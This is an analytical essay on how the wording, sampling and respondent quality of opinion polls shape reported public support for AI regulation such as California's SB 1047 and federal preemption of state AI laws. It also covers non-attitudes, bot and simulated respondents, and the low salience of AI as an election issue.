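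The institute's July question was much fairer, but it still favoured the bill. It described companies as liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions", so opposing the bill meant letting careless companies off. It presented opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", an insult that probably persuaded fewer people than another reason would have. It also left out the new agency and the $100 million threshold. The second omission probably hurt the bill, because respondents read that the bill would hit small developers hardest but not that it exempted nearly all of them.

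The September question is better evidence because Ball, who opposed the bill, and the institute, which supported it, both had to accept the wording before they saw the answers. Each had good reason to reject wording that favored the other side. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the campaign, calls this an adversarial collaboration. The September question mentioned audits, certification and a new board, which the July question had left out, yet support was nearly as high. Among people who took a side, 71% supported the bill in September, against 75% in July and 38% in the Bold Decision poll.

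The wording was still not entirely neutral. It gave the bill's official title, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' argument last. Like the other two, it did not mention the $100 million threshold. Ball's case against the bill concerned open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, which most voters have probably never thought about. The Chamber warned about jobs leaving the state, which voters understand, so a question co-written with the Chamber might have found less support for the bill.

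Answers to two follow-up questions suggest that the 62% support was soft. When the pollsters gave longer arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they named people and groups on each side, the result was 48% to 33%. The named supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large labour union, while the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. But the second question also gave arguments, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the names. The pollsters also didn't give different wordings to random groups, which would have shown which phrases mattered.

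Even within one poll, a campaign could choose which support figure to cite. In July, 74% supported requiring safety measures, 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted the governor to sign it, and 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it. Opposition did not exceed 20% on any of these questions. Most of the variation in support came from changes in the share of people who were not sure.

Removing the "not sure" option can make support for a bill look much stronger. In the Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov survey, respondents read about safety tests and threats to the power grid, but no opposing argument, and 78% supported the bill. Asked whether the governor should sign or reject it, with no third answer, 80% chose signing. Economic Security California Action, the project's Californian arm and a co-sponsor of the bill, publicised that figure. In the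 July survey, 52% wanted the governor to sign, but 34% were not sure. Among those who gave an answer, 79% wanted him to sign. The two surveys covered different populations, so the close match between 79% and 80% may be luck.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, about two weeks after the co-written poll. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Ball had said on the Lawfare podcast that transparency about such plans was a good idea. With a single question about SB 1047 as a whole, Ball would have counted only as an opponent, and similar views among voters would have been hidden.

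### A national standard or a block on state laws

The California polls also asked which level of government should regulate AI, and got opposite answers. Bold Decision found that 51% thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the co-written poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The condition about Congress probably matters a lot, because someone who prefers a federal law may still want a state law while there is no federal one.

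The same ambiguity affected the polls on preemption in November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws. TechNet and the Institute for Family Studies published the conflicting results described earlier. A third poll, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), covered 2,257 likely voters. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group that was campaigning against preemption. These are the main wordings:

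| Sponsor | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | A single national standard "is important so that American companies have clear rules" | 69% agree, 12% disagree |
| TechNet | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Congress using "a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% support, 57% oppose |
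| Demand Progress | Whether states should "be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence" | 52% should, 35% should not |
| Demand Progress | A single national standard with no further state rules, or a national minimum that states can add to | 34% single standard, 53% minimum |

A national standard can be a minimum that states may add to, or it can be the only law allowed. TechNet's respondents could support a standard without deciding which they meant. TechNet also asked them to choose between national and state policy, but left out the option of having both, which got 53% when Demand Progress offered it.

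TechNet's survey suggests that many of its respondents would have liked that combination. When asked whether national standards would make it easier for companies to follow the law in every state while leaving each state free to deal with its own residents' worries, 70% agreed, about as many as agreed with any of the statements for a single standard. It would be wrong to count all of them as supporters of a law to keep states out.

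The Institute for Family Studies asked directly about blocking state AI regulation, but it mentioned no federal rules to replace the state ones and no reason for doing so. It also tied the policy to a military bill, which some people might dislike as a legislative trick. Mentioning the bill probably made little difference. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), the institute had asked 763 voters in June about blocking state regulation for ten years, with no military bill, and found 18% in favour and 55% against.

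Demand Progress' questions are the most useful of the three because they describe both positions. They suggest that about a third of voters want to keep states out of AI regulation and a little over half do not. The group had no reason to exaggerate support for preemption. If anything, its earlier questions about whether respondents trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence would have lowered that support. When the group asked respondents to assume that Congress had passed a minimum standard, 56% still wanted states to be able to add rules, and 31% did not.

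Answers changed a good deal when the question named the parties. In Demand Progress' first question on the bill, which named no party, 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make AI laws and 41% said they should not. The group later explained that Republicans wanted to put preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill and Democrats opposed this, and gave an argument from each side. This time, 44% of Republicans sided with their party and 32% with the Democrats. The share of Democrats against preemption rose from 57% to 65%. The arguments may have caused some of the change, but partisan loyalty is a likely cause.

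By June 2026, the AI Policy Institute was offering respondents three positions instead of two. 20% said states should be allowed to set their own AI rules, 16% said they should not, and 50% said states should be allowed to regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute added the first and third groups and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent could add the second and third groups and report that 66% accept federal rules eventually replacing state ones. Both sums are correct, and neither would have been possible with TechNet's two options.

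### Experiments with AI questions

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a few words, because the polls differed in sample, date and earlier questions. A small experiment in TechNet's survey does. TechNet split its respondents into two groups and asked one whether "individual states" should be unable to control AI development for the rest of the country. The other group got the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% in the first group and 60% in the second, while disagreement was 17% and 23%. TechNet did not say how it formed the groups, but if it did so at random, naming two familiar states made people slightly less worried about state power. The difference in disagreement is probably not due to chance, although the difference in agreement could be.

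Wording made even less difference in an older test. In April 2023, YouGov asked three groups whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% with no context, 61% when people were given only the supporters' case, and 60% when they were given both sides' cases. So changing the wording does not always change the result, at least when the policy is simple and the description stays accurate.

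Text that people read before a question can also affect their answers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to adopt AI technology. The experiment varied the introductory text and not the policy question, but Bold Decision also used its forecast of 11 million jobs as introductory text.

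In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) varied who proposed a policy. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has argued against preemption. Their survey described to each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three randomly assigned positions on AI, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republican candidates who supported limiting state AI laws lost support among both parties' voters in strongly pro-Trump states, but not elsewhere. They warn that people's reports of how they would change their vote deserve some scepticism.

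They are less cautious about their own wording. They argue that the survey was not biased against AI companies because several respondents complained that it favoured the companies. But people who dislike AI enough to write an angry comment would probably think that even a neutral survey favoured the companies. Asking an AI company to review the questions first would have been a better check.

### Checks for any published AI poll

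- Find the full question and compare it with the headline. TechNet's summary reported that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a town council to set.

- Watch for verbs that settle the matter in advance. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) announced district polls on a preemption bill. Most people would oppose weakening a safety law, including some who would prefer one federal law to many state ones.

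- Read a summary of the bill from someone other than the sponsor, then check whether the pollster got its main provisions right. Look especially at which companies it covers and what would make them liable.

- Write down the answer you would have wanted to give. If it is missing, people who share your view had to choose something else.

- Turn every agree-or-disagree statement around. If you could imagine a majority agreeing with the reverse as well, treat the result as weak.

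- Look for the best argument on each side, in words its own supporters would accept. A question with one argument from each side can still be unfair if one of them is feeble.

- Add up everyone who answered "not sure" or "neutral". If the pollster offered no such answer, the percentages will look firmer than people's views are.

- Read the questions that came before. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is a good model, because it sets out the AI questionnaire along with the instructions for assigning respondents at random to two versions of the survey. If a sponsor publishes only selected questions, you can't rule out that the missing ones influenced the answers.

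- Check who answered each question. Demand Progress announced that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. The questionnaire shows that it put this question only to people who called themselves Democrats. The "independents" were presumably Democrats whom some other record listed as independent, and they can't stand for independents in general.

- Don't use the margin of error to judge the wording. It covers only the luck of who ended up in the sample. Fox News (2026) tells readers of its polls that question wording and order can influence results in addition to sampling error.

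- Look for a poll by someone who wanted the opposite result. If both found a majority for the same policy, the wording is unlikely to have created it. If they disagree, compare the two questions before averaging the numbers, because they may have asked about different policies.

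## Judging whether the answers are real opinions

Even a fairly worded question gets answers from people who have never thought about the subject. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

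A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone without a prior opinion makes up on the spot. Every opinion on Bishop's law was a non-attitude, though some people probably guessed what the law did and applied their general feelings about government. With a real bill such as SB 1047, some respondents have a view and others invent one, and their answers look the same in the results.

### Asking the same people twice

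Researchers usually look for non-attitudes with a panel survey, in which they interview the same people more than once. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a panel survey that had followed a group of Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if they had all answered by flipping a coin.

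Opinions didn't seem to be shifting gradually, because an answer from two years earlier predicted the latest answer no better than one from four years earlier, though some of these people might have changed their minds for good reasons. Converse inferred that the public consisted mostly of two groups: people with a fixed opinion, and people whose answers were effectively random. This explanation almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, where he put fewer than 20% of people in the fixed group. It fitted other issues less well. People who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it.

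*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reported similar wavering over a shorter period. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked roughly 830 people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to save money. Both questions let people say they hadn't thought about it. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Most of those who changed their answer moved to or from the middle of the scale or "unsure", while 13% of respondents switched sides on Russia and 10% on services.

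Zaller and Feldman disagreed with Converse about the cause. They argued that most people have many conflicting "considerations", or reasons to favour one side, on a political issue. A question brings some of these to mind, especially any that the person has thought about recently or that earlier questions raised, and the person averages them into an answer. Somebody who rarely thinks about the issue may base the answer on only one. In May, one teacher in their data wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

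A 1987 study looked for conflicting views behind people's survey answers. It interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June, with questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample to talk about each issue before answering, and asked the other half what had gone through their minds just after they answered. Among people who talked first, about 75% showed some sign of conflict on each issue. On job guarantees, 63% of them made at least one remark on each side, compared with 26% of those who explained themselves afterwards. Two weaknesses of the method are that people coding the remarks disagreed in 10–15% of cases, and that asking people to stop and think may itself produce second thoughts.

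The job guarantee is also among the most popular ideas in the AI polls. If Converse was right, part of that support is noise. If Zaller and Feldman were right, most supporters have a reason for their answer, but many also have a reason to oppose the policy, and an opponent's advert can remind them of it. In either case, a campaign should not expect support to stay at the level in its poll through a long fight over the bill.

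### Whether bad questions are to blame

The main reply to Converse is that people's opinions are steady and the questions measure them badly. Someone with a firm but moderate view might choose 4 on a seven-point scale one month and 5 the next, because the scale is vague. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers and explained people's presidential votes far better. With enough questions, they were nearly as stable as people's loyalty to a party.

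Suppose half the variation in answers to one question comes from people's steady views and half from random error. The same people's answers in two interviews will then have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means the first answer predicts the second perfectly. If a pollster averages the answers to *k* such questions, the errors partly cancel and the correlation rises to *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.8 for four questions and 0.91 for ten.

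But averaging cancels any random variation, including real wavering by people with no firm view. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, made this objection and looked for a test to separate the two explanations. One of their panels asked 475 Americans in 1972 and 1976 about four economic policies, including guaranteed jobs and higher taxes on the rich. Averaging the four answers raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, as the reply to Converse predicts.

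Freeder and colleagues divided people by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each of four policies. For those who got all four right in both years, the correlation between their own answers in the two years was 0.88. For those who got none right, it was 0.36. Both groups had answered the same questions, so vague wording can't easily explain the gap. General political knowledge can't easily explain it either, because it made much less difference. Using this and other American and British panels, Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20–40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

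Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, think both sides have missed a large part of the explanation. In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between, and on average 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording of older survey questions made no reliable difference. Showing people the same prompt before the question each time, which should have steadied their answers if Zaller and Feldman were right, had almost no effect.

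They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions, even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, gave no other information, and asked them to vote in four races. Voting for A every time was the best choice, but 45% of people split their votes between the candidates.

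Many of these surveys asked people to choose between invented candidates, so nobody had an earlier opinion of them. That makes the surveys weak evidence of how many voters have a view on AI. But they are a good reason not to treat every changed answer as a non-attitude, because some people who change their answer have a preference and don't express it consistently.

Ansolabehere and colleagues give pollsters decent grounds for saying that voters broadly want more control over AI, provided that many different questions show this, as the AI Policy Institute's eight questions on federal oversight did. Their result doesn't justify relying on a single question about a single bill, because there is nothing to average it with. Poll-based selection depends mostly on single questions. A campaign deciding between wage insurance and retraining can't average the two, because it needs a separate score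 for each.

### What a second interview adds

Suppose that 40% of voters have settled views on an AI bill and split 70 to 30 in favour, while the other 60% answer at random. The settled voters contribute 28 points of support (70% of 40) and the rest contribute 30 (half of 60), so the poll shows 58% in favour and 42% against.

Many other mixes of opinion would produce the same result. Everyone could have a settled view, with 58% in favour, or 16% could be firm supporters while the other 84% answered at random, half of them in favour. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the first interview alone, however many people take part.

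Now the pollster asks the same people again a month later, with the same wording. All the settled voters repeat themselves, as do half of the others by luck, so 70% give the same answer:

| | Support, second interview | Oppose, second interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support, first interview** | 43% | 15% | 58% |
| **Oppose, first interview** | 15% | 27% | 42% |
| **Total** | 58% | 42% | 100% |

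If everybody had a settled opinion, 100% would have repeated their answer. If only 16% did, 58% would have. When a share *s* of people are settled and the rest answer at random, the share who repeat themselves is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is 70%, then *s* is 40%. The other 60% answer at random, so half of them, or 30% of the whole sample, say they are in favour. Subtracting these from the 58% total support leaves 28% of the sample who are both settled and in favour, which is 70% of the settled group.

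Between the interviews, 30% of the public changed sides, with equal numbers moving in each direction. A second poll of different people would therefore have shown 58 to 42 again and looked like confirmation.

In this example, the random answers make the majority look smaller than it is among people with a real view. In real polls, though, respondents without a view probably don't split evenly, because the wording of the question influences them. If a favourable wording leads 80% of them to say yes, the poll shows 76% support, but if a hostile wording leads 80% of them to say no, it shows 40%, even though the people with a real view answer the same way in both polls.

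A leading question also makes opinion look firmer than it is. If both interviews used the favourable wording, 81% of people would give the same answer twice, and the formula would put the share with settled opinions at 62% instead of 40%. A pollster can detect this by giving a random half of the sample the hostile wording in the second interview. In that half, only 59% would repeat their answer.

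The calculation divides people into those with settled opinions and those who answer at random, which is too simple. Suppose instead that half the public supports the bill 89% of the time and the other half supports it 27% of the time. The poll would again show 58% in favour, and about 70% would again repeat their answer, yet nobody would be answering purely at random, and half the public would lean each way. Asking several related questions helps to tell these cases apart, since a person with a steady leaning should show it in most of their answers. Jenke and King's findings also suggest that the 40% is too low, because even people with settled opinions sometimes give the wrong answer.

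Re-interviewing people also has practical difficulties. They may remember their first answers if the pollster waits only a day, and they may have changed their minds for good reasons if the pollster waits a year. People who agree to a second interview may also have steadier opinions than those who drop out. The estimate is also rough, because with 600 people re-interviewed, the 70% has a margin of error of about four points. The margin on the settled share is twice as large, so the true settled share could be anywhere from about 33% to 47%. Even this rough estimate would be far more informative than another single poll with slightly different wording.

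### How settled opinions on AI are

Few pollsters have tried to find out whether the answers they collect are real opinions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 research review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues found general support for regulation and careful management of AI, but warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Although a database they drew on held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, they listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which measure opinion repeatedly over time, among the field's main gaps.

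Tracking studies that used new people in each round would only partly fill the gap, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as in the example. The polls on SB 1047 and on preemption all used single interviews, so nobody knows how many of the 62% who supported SB 1047 in the co-written poll would have supported it again a month later.

The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that opinions on particular AI policies are weakly held. One sign is that people don't know much about the policies. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, note that recent studies have found limited public knowledge of efforts such as the European Union's AI Act. They analysed a German government phone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Awareness of the EU rules depended mainly on how interested people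 were in AI and whether they had looked for information about it.

The survey asked people whether they had heard of the EU rules and whether they thought them appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, with "don't know" as an option. Pollsters should do the same for any AI bill, so that they can report separately on people who had heard of it. Those people's answers are more likely to reflect an opinion they already held.

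Many people answer "not sure" when a question explains little. Between a quarter and a third of respondents did so in the Annenberg and Institute for Family Studies polls, while only 13% took neither side after the long description of SB 1047 in the co-written poll. Some of the difference comes from the subject, but a description can also give people an opinion they didn't have. In the July 2024 poll on the same bill, more people were unsure about the governor signing it than about the bill itself, so a fair number took a side on the bill without being sure it should become law.

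A "not sure" option won't catch everyone without a view. The 1980 panel offered one, and half the respondents still changed their answer.

Opinions on AI can also be expected to be unstable because the parties have no familiar positions on it. In Freeder and colleagues' panels, the people with stable views were mostly those who knew where each party stood and agreed with their own. Voters have had little chance to learn this about AI, since neither party had a settled position when the 2026 campaign began. Opinion may become steadier once the parties choose sides, but it could also split along party lines, as it began to do when Demand Progress told respondents where each party stood on preemption. A campaign that picks an AI policy because voters of both parties like it could then lose one party's voters by adopting it.

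One of Jenke and King's questions closely resembles those in AI polls. It asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from wanting much tougher regulation of business to protect the environment to thinking regulation was already too much of a burden. When asked again in the same survey, 53% changed their answer. Moving one point counted as a change, so this overstates how many people changed sides, but the question was still the least stable of the 11 they compared. By comparison, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender.

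They recommend short questions in everyday language. This is difficult for AI bills, because the fairest question about SB 1047 was long and complicated. A pollster can ask a short question about each main provision, such as safety plans, audits and the power to sue, and average the answers to estimate how people feel about the whole bill. The pollster should still ask about the complete bill, since people can like every part of a law and dislike the combination.

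### Who is answering

All this assumes that respondents are real people who have read the question. In one of Jenke and King's experiments, about half of those who had only two seconds to answer a two-option question changed their answer when asked again, which is the rate that random answering would produce. With six seconds, 26% did. Ordinary polls have no two-second limit, but some respondents rush anyway, especially when careless answers earn the same reward as careful ones.

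Pollsters used to rely on calling random phone numbers, until most people stopped answering. *Using AI for Political Polling*, by Berger, Schneier and colleagues, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 36% of the people Pew called in 1997 would talk to it, but only 6% by 2018. Many pollsters now use opt-in panels, which are cheap and fast. Their members volunteer online and usually receive small payments. Probability-based panels, such as Pew's own, recruit people at random, typically by post, and then interview them online.

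In 2023, Pew compared opt-in and probability-based samples with official statistics and found the opt-in ones about half as accurate. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost nobody has. They were probably clicking "yes" regardless of the question.

A few careless respondents barely change a poll's estimate of a large majority, but they can greatly inflate its estimate of something rare. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything and 60% of the rest support a policy, the poll shows 62% support. If 2% of the rest have done something, such as joining a protest against AI, the poll shows 7%, more than three times the true figure. So an opt-in poll can show reasonably well that most voters want safety rules for AI, but it is much less reliable on how many have acted on that wish, or on what young voters think.

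Pollsters try to screen out careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that these checks no longer separate people from software. Westwood built an AI agent that fills in online surveys as an invented person and matches its writing to that person's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, for about five cents per survey. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

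Those polls were close, but most polls on AI regulation are not. Reversing the result of the co-written poll on SB 1047 would have taken more than 370 fake opponents in a sample of 1,018. Choosing policies by rank, however, depends on small differences. If two policies have 60% and 58% support among 1,000 people, adding 20 fake respondents who support only the second would tie them. Someone paid to complete as many surveys as possible could do this by accident, and a company with a stake in one of the policies could do it deliberately.

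Westwood showed what an agent can do but didn't measure how many agents are already taking surveys. Jenke and King have some evidence that their own samples contained few. They used Anthropic's Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents with the same mix of ages, incomes, party loyalties and other traits as their human sample, and asked them the same questions twice. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the human ones. If bots had made up much of the human sample, its answers should have been more stable.

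Asking one question twice could therefore become a useful check on a whole sample. It couldn't identify individual bots, since most real people also repeat their answer. It would probably work only until someone designed an agent to change its answers as often as people do. Westwood's agent kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent, but it would be easy to make an agent change some of them at random. For polls that will decide a platform, a panel that recruits people at random and checks who they are is safer.

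### Replacing respondents with simulations

Some firms openly sell simulated respondents instead of human ones. They usually give a language model a description of a person, including age, sex and politics, and have it answer as that person might. A campaign can then test hundreds of policies in an afternoon.

Berger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. On familiar subjects such as abortion and approval of the Supreme Court, its average answers and the differences between groups were fairly close to those in human surveys. But the simulated liberals mostly opposed American intervention in the Ukraine war and the simulated conservatives supported it, the reverse of the split among real people, because the model's training data ended in September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion.

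One proposal is to let each simulated person read the news that a similar human would see. Current models can search for news, so mistakes caused by missing recent news should now be rarer. But a new AI bill may have had almost no coverage for the model to find. Another proposal is to have the software flag subjects on which it is likely to be wrong and send those questions to people. By that standard, most questions about specific AI policies should go to people.

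A fair test of simulated respondents has to allow for human inconsistency. In the two-interview example, even a perfect simulation could predict only 70% of individual answers, because the rest depend on chance. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built a simulation of each person, and gave the simulations questions from a long-running social survey. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

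In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tried simulations of real individuals on 19 new studies, and the results were much worse. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations averaged about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. This suggests that a simulation's success on familiar questions is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. It doesn't rule out simulation for campaigns, which mostly need averages, because averages can be right even when the individual predictions are poor.

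Jenke and King found that simulated respondents give more stable answers than real people do, which is a more specific problem for AI policy. A campaign that ran the two-interview test on simulated respondents would conclude that voters had made up their minds, when real voters might be basing their answers on whatever they had heard that week.

A firm that sells simulated opinion on AI could settle some of these doubts fairly cheaply by publishing its predictions for a bill that no pollster has asked about, then paying an independent pollster to interview the same people twice, a month apart. The predictions would include the share of people who will say they are not sure and the share who will change their answer between interviews. Until a firm has done this several times, campaigns would do better to use simulations to find confusing questions before a poll, where a mistake does little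 harm.

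## Measuring how much voters care

An AI policy can be popular but have low salience, because voters can hold a firm opinion on it without basing their vote on it.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 voters support a licence for AI developers and 2,500 oppose it. Of these, 2% of supporters and 8% of opponents care enough to change their votes over it. A candidate who proposes the licence gains 120 votes and loses 200, although supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

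So a pollster needs to measure salience separately on each side. People are poor at predicting whether a policy would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone warned about their own survey. Pollsters therefore mostly use indirect measures instead of asking directly, and AI's score depends heavily on which measure they choose.

### AI's score on each measure

An open question asks people to name an issue in their own words. Gallup (2026) asks adults every month to name the country's most important problem. For the Pew report *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Fox News also used an open question in April 2026. The political scientist Andrew Hall pointed out in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that Fox had put only 1% of the answers under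 "Other", so at most 1% could have been about AI.

A pollster can also rank AI against a fixed list of issues, as Blue Rose Research does. Or the pollster can measure prompted concern by naming AI and asking how important or urgent it is. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports one such question from May, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several from the autumn.

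| What people judged | Pollster, 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, open question | Gallup, July | Under 0.5% |
| Most important issue, open question | Fox News, April | 1% at most |
| Issue candidates should discuss, open question | Pew, July | Under 4% |
| Importance compared with other issues | Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 29th of 39 |
| Whether AI is among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% |
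| Urgency of federal action on AI regulation | Fox News, May | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Importance of AI guardrails | Quinnipiac, September | 91% important |

The open questions probably miss some concern about AI. Gallup's nearest category is the advancement of computers and technology, which reached 1% only in April. Gallup could count someone who says "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, and someone angry about a power bill under the cost of living. But it accepts more than one answer, and the July answers added up to 133%, so people could have mentioned AI second.

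Politicians also may not be able to ignore an issue just because few people name it in answer to an open question. In Gallup's July survey, 1% named abortion, under 0.5% named guns, and nobody named Social Security. Politicians are careful with all three because they know many voters would start to care if the law changed. The political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion. So far, it gives AI safety rules less protection. A pensioner would notice a smaller payment within a month, but hardly anyone would notice the repeal of a safety test for AI models unless something then went wrong.

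Blue Rose's ranking has a different weakness. It doesn't show how far apart the issues are, so AI might be just behind the issue in 20th place or a long way behind it. AI rose fastest on the list, but an issue near the bottom has the most room to rise. Hall wrote in May that pollsters he had spoken to did not think AI's importance had increased since January.

AP-NORC's 35% is low compared with the figures for other issues in the same survey, where 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent called more than three of the five issues "most important". On election day, when the AP Voter Poll asked for the top issue facing the country, about four in ten voters said the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three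 in ten for all other issues combined.

The figures for urgency and guardrails come without a comparison. Fox's 77% would mean more if the pollsters had also asked the same people how urgent other issues were, such as repairing bridges. The figure still suggests that few voters would be annoyed with a politician for working on AI regulation.

People who work in Congress seem to pay more attention to the low figures for voter concern about AI. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% included the cost of living and 6% included AI or data centres.

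### Why prompting raises the number

The best comparison of prompted and unprompted answers about catastrophic risk comes from two British surveys. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them pick up to three, about 17% chose AI or robots.

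AI's share was nearly twice as high when people chose from YouGov's list as when they answered the open question, and not simply because people tick more boxes when they see a list. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes on average, while almost everyone answering the open question gave three. That should have made YouGov's figures lower, as it did for climate change, which 38% chose from the list and 58% named unprompted.

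Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons. People may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may already have thought of it but worry that writing it down would look silly, until seeing it on a list makes it respectable. The first explanation seems more likely, because respondents typed their answers online with no interviewer to embarrass them. That explanation also fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer from whatever is on their mind.

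If that is right, the unprompted figure could rise quickly after a serious accident or a month of heavy news coverage. The survey is more than two years old, so the figure may have risen already.

People can name a danger without caring about it politically. About 25% of Britons named asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events, far more than named AI, but asteroid defence isn't a major election issue. Prompted questions can also produce strikingly high estimates of danger. In an earlier American survey by the same organisation, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Voters who acted on a 15% chance of extinction would presumably rank AI above petrol prices.

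### What people would give up

A harder test is whether people would accept a trade-off. EconoTimes reported that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and 80% chose protection while 19% chose innovation.

But neither question asks respondents to give up anything of their own. The harm would fall on AI companies or on the country's technological lead, as in Change Research's question about falling behind China. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may even see slower development as a benefit. The answers are therefore closer to concern expressed when prompted than to a willingness to make a sacrifice.

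To test whether people would make a sacrifice for a policy, a pollster has to tell them what it would cost them. The pollster can randomly assign respondents to read about the same policy at different costs, such as $1, $5 or $20 a month on household bills. How quickly support falls as the cost rises shows how much people value the policy. In 2018, AP-NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago asked Americans about paying a monthly charge to fight climate change. A little over half said they would pay $1, and fewer than a quarter said they would pay $40.

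People usually say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, so the dollar amounts may be too high. Comparisons between policies are more reliable. A campaign choosing between an AI safety agency and a retraining programme could test both at the same prices and see which loses support faster as the price rises.

### Politics when few voters are watching

Low salience affects who gets their way. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers of companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted. Takeover law is complicated and few voters follow it, so politicians had little to gain by mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise, often in informal working groups. Executive pay, by contrast, made headlines and angered people, which gave politicians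 a reason to defy the managers.

Much of AI policy resembles takeover law in that the details are technical, the companies know them best, and voters are focused on everyday concerns such as grocery prices. The veto of SB 1047 fits this pattern because business opponents prevailed over a popular bill, although Governor Newsom also objected to the bill's design.

Technology companies can lose even when AI ranks low with voters. The Senate rejected the ban they wanted on state AI laws, partly because state officials and children's groups had organised against it. When the public has little interest in an issue, the decision is left to organised groups, which don't all want the same thing. Safety advocates can sometimes win a technical rule with little public attention, particularly when the industry doesn't mind it much.

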